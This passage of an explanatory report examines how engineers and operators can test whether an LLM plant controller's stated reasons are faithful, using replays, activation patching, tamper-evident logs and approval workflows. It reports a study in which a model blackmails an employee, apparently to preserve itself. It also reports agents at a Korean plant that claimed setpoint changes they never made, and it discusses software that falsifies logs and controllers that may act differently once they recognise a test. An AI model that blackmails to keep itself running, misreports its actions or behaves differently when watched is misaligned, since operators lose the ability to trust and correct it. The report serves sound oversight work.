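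The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries, but the overall result comes from 30 audits, of which 23 were violations. The 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from about 59% to 88%. The rates for the three subjects cannot all come from those 30 audits, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 audits, 92% at least 12, and 20% at least 5, for a total of at least 40.

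A bigger problem is that Khanzadeh counts an agent's correction of a planted error as a violation. In one audit, the planted step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still reached its original answer. Khanzadeh writes that agents often noticed the contradiction and corrected it, which is good for accuracy but "catastrophic for *faithfulness*". That conclusion does not follow, because an agent that writes down its correction and then acts on the corrected belief has accurately described its reasoning. If someone planted "the outdoor air is at 40 °C" in a controller's trace while the sensor showed 24 °C, a good controller would go back to the sensor reading, and Project Ariadne would penalize it for doing so.

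Jia and Mu avoided this by distinguishing corrected errors from ignored ones. Khanzadeh's low rate for mathematics fits other evidence that written steps matter more when a task requires calculation.

Another weakness of planted text is that the model would often never have written it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in scenarios where a model may blackmail an employee, apparently to preserve itself. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the rate of blackmail. They then had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and selected one with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. If an edit fails to change a command, the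 reason may therefore be only that the model was unlikely to write that text.

Deleting a step is difficult too, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by sampling repeatedly until the idea was absent from the whole trace. They applied the method to statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader of the original traces would probably have taken for the main cause of the blackmail. These statements were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

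The researchers also moved reasoning traces between prompts. A small model answered 40 questions with a misleading hint and did not mention the hint in its reasoning. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, attached each partial trace to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 completions. The more of the trace they transferred, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The unmentioned hint had influenced the reasoning text, which then influenced the answer.

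An engineer could do the same with the chilled-water example by taking a trace written when electricity was cheap and attaching it to an input with the usual price. If the model still lowered the setpoint, the price would have influenced the action at least partly through the written reasoning. The engineer needs to be able to both see and supply the model's trace, so this test can't be used with services that return only a summary.

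### Counterfactuals that include the plant

The replays described so far end when the controller issues a command. An investigator may also want to know what the plant would have done next and how the controller would have responded. This requires a simulator, because each command changes the readings that later commands depend on. A simulator also helps with coupled sensors, since it can generate a full set of readings consistent with drier air. Shioda and colleagues used their simulator similarly, restoring a simulated building to saved moments to test predictions.

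*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) presents such a test for an LLM that configures a 5G base station. An operator types a request, the model turns it into settings, the network runs, and the model reports the results. The test estimates what the operator would have seen after a different request under the same conditions.

To do so, it has to hold two kinds of chance fixed. One is the model's own random draws. The model picks each token by adding a random number $U_v$ to the log-probability of every token $v$ and taking the largest sum:

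$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \,(\log P_v + U_v)$$

If the software saves the random numbers used to sample an action, it can reuse them with a changed prompt. In an invented example, a controller chooses between "lower", with probability 0.9, and "hold", with probability 0.1. It adds a random number to the natural log of each probability and picks the action with the larger sum. The random numbers are 0.2 and 1.0, so the sums are 0.09 and −1.30, and the controller lowers the setpoint. When the prompt is changed to give the usual electricity price, the probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75. The same random numbers now give −1.19 and 0.71, so the controller holds. This replay shows how the change affects one past decision, whereas the earlier replays gave only rates. The result depends on the sampling method, because another method with the same probabilities could pair the original and replayed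 actions differently.

The other source of chance is the environment, such as unrecorded radio conditions. Farzaneh and colleagues trained a neural network to infer these conditions from the settings and the observed performance, then fed the inferred conditions and the new settings into a simplified simulator. Across 100 test cases, the predicted throughput was 46% closer to the true result than a fresh run of the full network with new random conditions, and the predicted delay was 33% closer. Another version returns a set of reports, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth with high probability.

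These results come from favourable conditions. The "real" network was an emulator built with the same software as the simulator, so the mismatch was probably smaller than between a real plant and its model. The researchers changed the operator's request, not a sensor reading, and did not examine whether the model's reasons were faithful. Their method could still answer the investigator's question if applied to a reading the model had cited.

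### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

It would take less work to ask the controller, "What would have made you leave the setpoint alone?" Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this kind of question on seven models. Each model made simple predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, and was then asked to alter the description so that its prediction would change. The researchers gave the altered description to the same model in a fresh session to check whether the prediction did change.

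The changes that the models suggested usually did alter their decisions, but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house that the data allowed in 46% of cases when it had to raise a house above the threshold, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models mostly suggested one that was too small. In a task about income, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. If an LLM that controls a plant has the same problem, and an operator asks what would have made it hold the setpoint, it might answer freezing weather, which is true but too large a change to be useful, or one point less humidity, which probably wouldn't have changed its decision.

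Those models are now old. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed edits that changed their own decisions. It also found that prompting models with rationales produced smaller edits, closer to the evidence that people consider important, but these better-looking edits were again less faithful because they changed the decision less often.

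A different approach is to measure whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had five predictor models guess how a model would answer a related case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

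If a predictor's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because a quarter of its errors are gone. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, so the explanations carried information about how the models decided. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

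Researchers disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each predicted the other about as well as itself. Training greatly improved these predictions, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript.

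The two studies also differ on whether explanations are useful. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations by models without extra training did not help predictors at all. They suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. The gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* came from decisions about structured records, while Karvonen and colleagues tested odd behaviours and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Routine setpoint decisions are more like the structured records. A strange command that prompts an investigation is more like an odd behaviour, so the model's explanation of it deserves less trust.

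Several groups are trying to train models to describe themselves better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to predict what happens when part of the input is missing. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the goal as consistency between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour. Developers can reach it by changing either the descriptions or the behaviour. Changing the behaviour alters the controller, so a plant that did this would have to test the controller's performance again.

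Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations, with less success. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently named specific changes and were often wrong. A self-prediction is most useful for choosing what to replay next, and the replay can confirm or refute it in a few minutes.

### Tests on internal activations

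With an open-weight model, an engineer can also change the numbers that the network computes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the standard method, called activation patching, with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one word position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change. If it doesn't, the relevant information lies elsewhere.

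For the chilled-water example, the two prompts would be the original input, with the low price, and the same input with the usual price. An engineer could copy activations from the low-price run into the usual-price run and see which ones make the model lower the setpoint. This could show where in the network the price influences the command, which replays cannot do. It is laborious, though, because a model with 40 layers and an input of 2,000 tokens has 80,000 places to patch, and one pair of prompts is seldom enough.

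A strong enough push on a network's activations can disrupt its output regardless of what the push represents. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore compares pushes in random directions with pushes along the direction that a classifier associates with a "yes" or "no" answer. If random pushes flipped the answer just as often, the learned direction would have no special role. Esakkiraja and colleagues used a similar push to make a model set the volume instead of declining to play a song. Their classifier had estimated only a 16% chance of a function call beforehand, so the push overturned a fairly clear decision.

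Other tools only read activations and translate them into words or lists of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues gave three such tools to a language model that had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never the link between them. In cases where the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output contained an explicit description of that link only 0.6% of the time.

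The same kinds of tools have helped uncover hidden habits that researchers had trained into models. But for a question such as whether the electricity price mattered, replaying the input with a different price takes less work and gives a direct answer. Tests on activations make more sense when no clean edit to the input exists, for instance if an engineer suspects that a controller behaves differently because it has recognised a test.

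### When the LLM describes an optimiser

Checking an explanation is much easier if an optimiser chose the command and the LLM only describes it. The optimiser's limits and costs are explicit, and its solution shows which limits are binding, meaning that they restrict the solution. For each limit, the optimiser can report a multiplier, or shadow price, which is how much the cost would fall if that limit were relaxed slightly. A limit that is not binding has a multiplier of zero. If the LLM writes that the controller reduced flow because of a pressure limit, but that limit's multiplier is zero, the limit did not bind.

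Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, work through an example with an optimiser of the kind common in refineries. One output is at its upper limit and a second is at its lower limit. Relaxing the first limit would save 56.22 per unit, and relaxing the second would save 1.95. A third output is far from its limit. An explanation that cited the third output would be wrong, and one that cited only the second would omit the constraint that costs more.

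Using the extra room would save 81.37 on the first input and cost 25.14 more on the second, which accounts for the saving of 56.22 apart from a small rounding difference. With dozens or hundreds of variables, staff cannot work through such tables by eye. Siang and O'Connor write that operators who get no satisfactory answer to a question like "why is the LP cutting feed rate?" may switch the controller off. Siang and O'Connor therefore pair each binding limit with the input mainly responsible for holding it, and an LLM could then put these pairs into words.

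A predictive controller may act to avoid crossing a limit in the future, so current readings may not explain its action. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) describes a greenhouse at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C. The controller starts cooling because it predicts 28 °C three steps later if it does nothing. To test this explanation, the software removes the action from the plan and checks whether the temperature would then cross the limit. GPT-4o writes the final explanation from this evidence but does not look for causes itself.

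The explanations still matched those written by people only partly. On a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement, the method scored 0.48 for the greenhouse, 0.39 for a building and 0.41 for a chemical process. LIME, a general-purpose explanation method, scored 0.31. Calibrating the method to a particular plant for two or three days raised the score to about 0.88. The task was difficult partly because the greenhouse's comfort limits were penalties in the cost function rather than hard limits, so they had no multipliers of their own. The software also checks possible causes in a fixed order, starting with safety limits, and reports the first one that the evidence supports. It may therefore report a safety limit as the main cause when the electricity price mattered more.

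Operators often want to know why the controller did not do something else. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) answers such questions for project schedules and university degree plans. If the method were applied to a cooling plant, an operator could ask why the second chiller is running. The software would add the condition that this chiller stays off and look for a plan at least as good as the current one. If none existed, it would extract a smallest set of conflicting conditions, perhaps the cooling load, the first chiller's capacity and the room temperature limit. The LLM would then turn that set into a sentence. Without the extracted conditions, LLMs sometimes wrongly claimed that an alternative was impossible, and providing the conditions reduced such errors.

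These checks don't test whether the optimiser's model of the plant is correct. If the model underestimates the first chiller's capacity, an accurate explanation of the optimiser's decision will include a limit that the real equipment doesn't have. The checks also don't cover choices made for the optimiser, such as its limits or how much weight it puts on energy use. In some designs an LLM makes these choices, and its stated reasons for them need the same replays as any other LLM controller's.

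## How operators and investigators can inspect a decision

Engineers can replay a decision only if they have the exact input behind it, and accident investigators need to know which command reached the equipment. Both tasks depend on the records the plant's software saved at the time.

### What one log entry should hold

The table shows an invented log entry for one decision by an LLM controller that sets the temperature of a building's chilled water.

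| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and time | No. 48,212; input sent to the model at 14:10:02, output complete at 14:10:11 |
| Exact input | All 3,140 tokens, stored as the model received them |
| Sensor quality flags | Humidity sensor H1 "uncertain" since 13:52, all others "good" |
| Model and prompt version | Model file v3.2, prompt template 14 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, random seed 7741 |
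| Retrieved documents | Cooling-plant procedure, revision 7, section 3 |
| Tool calls | Historian query for humidity from 13:30 to 14:10, with the values returned |
| Reasoning trace | Full trace, 410 tokens |
| Stated reason | "Humidity has risen from 52% to 58% since 13:30. A setpoint of 6.7 °C will bring it below 55% by 14:30 without starting the second chiller. I put comfort ahead of energy cost." |
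| Proposed command | Lower the chilled-water setpoint from 7.2 to 6.7 °C |
| Checks | Permitted range: passed. Largest permitted step: passed |
| Human approval | Shift operator approved 6.7 °C at 14:11:48, valid for one minute |
| Command sent | 6.7 °C at 14:11:49 |
| Value read back | 6.7 °C at 14:11:51 |
| Link to previous entry | Hash (a digital fingerprint) of entry 48,211 |

The log must record the input as the model received it, because the software may have changed it first. Agents that run for a long time often summarise their older history to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Suppose an operator typed "stay above 7 °C until the pump is repaired" in the morning and the summary dropped it. A log that held only the operator's message would make it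 look as if the model had ignored the instruction, when the instruction was missing from its input.

The log needs separate fields for the proposed command, the command sent and the value read back, because a mismatch between them points to the fault. If the proposed command differs from the one sent, a safety layer or a backup controller intervened. If the command sent differs from the value read back, the equipment or the connection failed. Such records revealed that agents at the Korean plant had reported setpoint changes they never made.

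The log should also include commands that never reached the equipment. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design for medical billing and software security in which every decision produces exactly one entry. When the software refuses a proposal, the entry names the rule the proposal would have broken. In a plant, repeated refusals under the same rule could show engineers that a model is applying its limits incorrectly, even though nothing has gone wrong with the equipment.

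Shah and Kathrotia also propose marking each check as either a fixed rule or another model's judgment. An investigator can rerun a fixed rule and get the same result, but to inspect a model's judgment they need that model's prompt and output in the log. Existing logs often lack basic fields. In a study they cite, agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

### Logs that reveal tampering

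An append-only log lets software add entries but not change or delete them, so a correction becomes a new entry. A hash chain makes it possible to detect whether someone has broken that rule. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different string. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that computes the hash of each entry from the previous entry's hash $h_{i-1}$, the entry's number $i$ and its content $e_i$:

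$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, i \,\Vert\, e_i)$$

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the double bars mean that the software joins the pieces. If someone later changes 6.7 °C to 7.0 °C in entry 48,212, the entry's content will no longer match its hash. If they also recompute the hash, it will no longer match the copy stored in entry 48,213. A program that checks the entries from the first one onward will find the mismatch in either case.

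A person who controls the whole file can change an entry and recompute every later hash, producing a chain with no breaks. To detect this, the plant has to regularly copy the latest hash somewhere that person cannot alter, such as storage that doesn't allow overwriting.

The system in *aiAuthZ* can also erase the private content of old entries without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover fingerprints of the content. The log still proves that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but an engineer can no longer replay the decision. A plant should therefore keep the full input for as long as it might need to investigate.

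A model's stated reason can still be false. If the model invents a humidity reading, the chain shows only that nobody has changed the reading since the software saved it.

### Whether the log is complete

The software that writes the log can also record events incorrectly from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software around a coding agent write false records while the agent ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the software had computed the hashes from the false entries.

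Records can also lose content by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used program for operating coding agents. It accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several together, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls the model had made, and nothing in them showed that anything was missing.

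Signatures and hash chains cannot show that a log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another tamper-evident log and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a log written by the audited party cannot establish completeness. Suppose a controller's log lists two setpoint changes, both with approvals. The controller may have made only those two, or it may have made a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so an investigator cannot tell them apart by reading it.

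Careful reading does not help much in spotting altered records either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, choosing changes that were hard to spot, and had three people read each copy. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. The language model that was best at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones.

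A second record, written by separate software, worked far better. Dai and colleagues saved everything that passed between the model and the software around it, then had a program compare this copy with the official record. In a test on new runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

A plant's historian already provides part of a second record of the LLM controller's actions, because it saves setpoints regardless of what the controller's software logs. An auditor can compare the historian with the controller's log to find logged commands missing from the historian and setpoint changes missing from the log. The historian doesn't save the requests sent to the model or its replies, so the plant would need separate software to copy them.

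With both records, an auditor can test a claim such as "an operator approves every setpoint change". Zhao requires the plant to specify in advance which policy and period the claim covers, which records will settle it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will decide. There are then three possible verdicts:

- The records contradict the claim if they show one change without a valid approval, provided that the approval log is complete for that period.
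- They support the claim only if independent evidence shows that the auditor has seen every change and each one has an approval.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates these verdicts with an invented company whose agent sends emails. For one email, the agent's log contains an on-screen confirmation, but the company's authorization server has no matching approval, which contradicts the company's claim. Another email appears in the mail gateway's log but not in the agent's, and the verdict is undecidable because people also use the agent's account. A plant would have the same problem if operators and the LLM controller changed setpoints through one account.

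The record of an approval also has to include what the person approved. The sample entry records approval of 6.7 °C for one minute. If it recorded only that the operator had pressed "approve", nobody could tell whether the operator had seen 6.7 °C or some other value.

### Three kinds of claim in a stated reason

Operators and investigators can use a complete log to see what the model wrote, but they must then check whether what the model wrote is correct. The stated reason in the sample entry contains three kinds of claim, and each kind needs different evidence.

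| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Humidity has risen from 52% to 58% since 13:30 | Compare it with the plant historian |
| A setpoint of 6.7 °C will bring humidity below 55% by 14:30 without starting the second chiller | Simulate the change from the current state, then compare the forecast with the historian after 14:30 |
| The model put comfort ahead of energy cost | The log cannot settle this |

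The easiest check is to compare the reason with the historian's data, which software can do before the operator sees the reason. But the historian stores what the sensor reported, which may differ from the real humidity, so the entry needs quality flags and a second sensor is useful.

A simulation can also be wrong, so a mismatch shows only that the model and the simulator disagree. The data historian will later show the actual humidity at 14:30, but not what would have happened at the old setpoint. Software can score each of the controller's forecasts against these records, and within weeks an engineer would know how far to trust the forecasts.

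The claim about comfort concerns why the model issued the command. Even a full reasoning trace that compares comfort with cost shows only that the model wrote the comparison. To find out whether cost affected the command, an engineer has to rerun the model on the same input with different electricity prices.

Many of the reasons an LLM gives combine a claim about the plant with a claim about why it issued a command. For example, "I lowered the setpoint because humidity is rising" implies both that humidity is rising and that this caused the command. If only the humidity has been checked, a green tick beside the whole sentence would encourage operators to believe both claims, so the screen should mark each one separately.

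### Approving a setpoint change

Suppose an operator has about two minutes to respond to the proposal in the sample entry. The operator checks the command first and finds that the new setpoint is within the laboratory range of 4.4 to 21.1 °C used earlier, the step is small, and no one is working on the chiller.

The historian confirms that sensor H1's reading rose from 52% to 58%, but the entry marks H1 as uncertain. A second sensor in the same duct also rose, from 51% to 57%, so the air is probably getting more humid. If the second sensor had stayed at 51%, the operator should have refused the change and asked someone to inspect H1.

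The software has already simulated both setpoints. At 7.2 °C, humidity reaches 60% by 14:30. At 6.7 °C, it falls only to 56%, so the model's forecast of less than 55% looks too low. The cooling load peaks at 23.9 kW, below the 25 kW at which the plant would prepare to start its second chiller, so the simulation supports that part of the forecast.

The operator approves the change because it should reduce humidity without starting another chiller. The operator does not rely on the model's claim about comfort, and adds a note that the forecast seems wrong. An investigator who later reads the log can see that the operator accepted the command but not all of the model's reasoning.

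This process depends on software that retrieves the second sensor's reading and runs the simulation beforehand, because an operator who had to open several screens to do this would probably run out of time.

### GE Vernova's assistant at two gas power plants

Some claims concern the plant's programmed logic, such as which conditions can shut down a turbine. The logic is explicit but may be spread across thousands of pages. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe how GE Vernova, a maker of gas turbines and control systems, built an assistant that retrieves this logic. Two gas power plants use the assistant to investigate alarms and trips (automatic protective shutdowns). Engineers previously traced the causes of a trip through block diagrams by hand, which could take a senior engineer hours.

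The assistant has read-only access to the plant's alarms and historian, and it cannot send commands. Site rules forbid data from leaving the plant, so the language model runs on a local server.

GE Vernova abandoned two earlier prototypes. The first used a model that reads images to reconstruct the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF, the format engineers normally exchanged. Results from single pages looked plausible. On a sample of 100 pages, Qwen 3.5, a large open-weight model, copied 75% of the equations correctly, but its accuracy fell to 36% on the full document. Only 51% of the connections it reported between signals and blocks were real. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 4% of equations and 24% of connections right on the sample.

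About 65% of the pages weren't diagrams, and the model wrongly identified components on them. It also missed connections that continued from one page to the next. The full run took 3.1 hours on four high-end processors and cost about $124. Fu and Gabriel then learned from the plant's controls engineers that the software used to write the logic could export it directly as a table. Loading that table took less than 10 seconds.

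The second prototype used the exported logic but let the language model plan each search by choosing which tools to call and when to stop. The researchers compared it with a version in which fixed software ran the search. Both versions used the same local model and answered 40 questions three times each.

| | Model plans the search | Fixed search |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for correct answers | 85% | 94% |
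| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Average database requests per question | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Overlap of retrieved items between runs (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 1.0 |

When the model planned the search, it made between 0 and 31 database calls, so it sometimes answered without retrieving any evidence. For an investigator, overlap in the retrieved evidence may matter more than speed, because two engineers who ask the same question about a trip should receive the same evidence.

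The system now in use stores the control logic as a graph, a network that shows which signals feed which blocks. A block is a small operation such as an AND gate or a timer. At one site the graph covers seven controllers and has 221,406 nodes. The assistant answers a question in four steps:

1. It assigns the question to one of eight types, such as "what feeds this signal?" Fixed rules do this where possible, and the language model does it otherwise. If no type fits, the assistant declines to answer.
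2. Fixed software finds the named signal or block. If the name occurs in several places, the assistant asks the user which one to use. One block name appears in more than 150 places in a single controller.
3. Fixed software traces the connections, up to a set depth and number of nodes, and notes whether a limit cut the search short.
4. The language model explains the result in words. The user also sees the retrieved graph, which the model cannot change.

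Engineers rebuild the graph from a new export whenever the control logic changes, so they can trace an answer to a particular version.

Fu and Gabriel tested the assistant on a real trip from October 2025. The protection signal meant that a compressor valve was not in its commanded position. The assistant traced the signal to a block with the equation (A + D) · ~B · C, which is true when A or D is true, B is false and C is true. A was the gap between the commanded and measured positions, and D kept the signal on once it had started. The equation gives the conditions that can cause a trip but not which one occurred. A separate tool found the cause in the historian. The valve had not moved when the command fell from 100 to 40, and its measured position had stayed near 97.

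The published answer also shows why users need to see the graph. The equation and the chain of signals agree with the retrieved logic, but the model describes a group of inputs as "tank level and pressure indicators", possibly because their names begin with TNK. One of them, TNK14HS2_SEL, shares the code 14HS with a signal that the same answer calls a speed condition, so these inputs are more likely speed thresholds than tank levels. An engineer who checked only the equation would miss this error, and an operator who trusted the wording might look for a problem with a tank.

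The evidence for the assistant is still limited. All the test questions came from templates and concerned the logic around one alarm. Another language model graded the answers. Fu and Gabriel did not measure whether operators worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

The design works because the cause of a trip exists as readable logic, which software can retrieve exactly and anyone can compare with the model's wording. No equivalent logic exists to show why an LLM controller chose 6.7 °C. The same approach can still supply the facts an operator needs to judge a proposal, such as the conditions that start a second chiller.

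### Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

A well-designed screen helps only if people use it to reject bad commands. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output, either by following wrong advice or by missing problems the system does not flag.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a study of 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The participants were in four groups with different levels of support. One group worked without alarm rationalization, the process of reviewing a plant's alarms so that operators see the ones that matter. Another had an AI system to support its decisions. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, compares alarm and procedure displays in a simulated control room.

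In plant simulations, AI support can improve operators' performance and reduce their workload. It can also reduce their situation awareness (how well they know what is happening in the plant) as they come to depend on the system's guidance. These experiments compare whole packages of support, so they do not show what effect an explanation has on its own or whether it would help operators spot a bad recommendation.

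*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Air traffic controllers watched two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage simulated traffic while a display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers said the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could do this because the display showed a specific factor they knew how to judge. The sessions did not measure whether the display helped them stop bad instructions.

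Explanations can also make decisions worse. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on a study by Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. Those given recommendations with explanations could make worse decisions than those given only recommendations. But *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* found that detailed explanations improved people's diagnoses of faults in a simulated spacecraft task, particularly when the evidence was uncertain.

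Some of this disagreement may arise because some AI outputs are harder to check than others. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Evaluators can't check an innovation proposal against a sensor, but an operator can easily check a claim that humidity has reached 58%. A stated reason that gives specific readings should therefore help an operator more than one that appeals to comfort or efficiency.

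People may correctly reject bad advice without using the explanations that come with it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each doctor examined the patient, chose doses of two treatments and then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system, along with four kinds of explanation. The researchers had written all the recommendations and made a third of them unsafe.

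The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In 92% of the unsafe cases, they said they would either stop the recommendation or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Eye-tracking data from 19 doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations or look back more often at the patient's monitor or chart.

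The doctors probably recognised unsafe doses by comparing them with their own choices. The unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had no time pressure, so the results are weak evidence about subtle errors in a busy control room. The study also had no trials without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations made any difference.

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. The evidence for bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it under similarly realistic conditions. This is encouraging for experienced plant operators, though they may see far more recommendations in a shift than participants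 see in an experiment.

### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants assessing pathology images moved their estimates towards the AI's advice, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it.

This is a modest increase, and relying on advice is harmful only when the advice is wrong. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. An operator's confidence in an approval is therefore poor evidence that the operator checked it.

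The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A control screen that lets operators accept a proposal with one click but requires a written explanation for every refusal would discourage them from rejecting wrong proposals in the same way.

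*Trusting the Tool* also cites research that found people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study chose their own doses first, which may help explain why they caught so many unsafe recommendations. An operator could enter a preferred setpoint before seeing the controller's proposal. Doing this for every change would remove much of the benefit of automation, but a plant could require it for large changes and a random sample of routine ones.

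Frequent approvals also add to an operator's workload, and an operator who has approved hundreds of good proposals may stop reading them. Zhao suggests having a person approve a defined group of actions instead of each one. For example, an operator could approve any setpoint between 6.5 and 7.5 °C until 16:00 and review only proposals outside that range. The auditor could still check every command against the approval. This takes less of the operator's attention, but nobody reviews the reasons for changes within the range, so the range itself must be safe.

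### Approving a command and understanding it

An approval log records that someone using a particular account accepted a command but, as Zhao points out, not what that person understood. The operator's understanding matters most when conditions change and they have to predict what the controller will do next, or take over from it.

In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Dow engineer Ashcraft describes an AI adviser that offers operators several ways to fix a problem and identifies the most profitable. Ashcraft worries that less experienced operators could carry out a recommendation without understanding why the problem arose. They may also be more willing to use AI than experienced operators. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that students were more willing to use it than experienced air traffic controllers were.

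The Norwegian offshore regulator Havtil warns in *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* that automation can make it harder to notice faulty sensor data or unexpected interactions between systems. Serious incidents can develop quickly if drilling crews can't see what a system is doing and why, or when they need to intervene.

Researchers can test whether people understand an AI system by asking them to predict what it will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw charts with highlighted sections that showed what a simulated AI had based its classification on. They practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test, in which 29 people predicted an agent's next move before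 and after reading explanations of its behaviour. They also had to identify false statements in the explanations.

Asking people to predict a decision tests their understanding better than asking whether they approve of it, because a person can correctly predict a decision and still disagree with it. A plant could use prediction tests in simulator training. An instructor would show operators a saved plant state, change one reading and ask what the LLM controller would do, then run the controller to check. The exercise should include some bad proposals so that the instructor can also count how many the operators reject.

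This would also show the harm that unfaithful reasons do. In the earlier replay example, an operator who believed the stated reason would expect the controller to lower the setpoint whenever humidity rose, but the controller usually lowered it only when electricity was also cheap.

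## Limits on actions that do not depend on the explanation

An operator who believes an LLM's false explanation may approve a bad command. A safety layer can limit the damage because it allows or blocks each command without using the explanation. Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system as a backup, which is covered by the standard IEC 61511.

### One command, check by check

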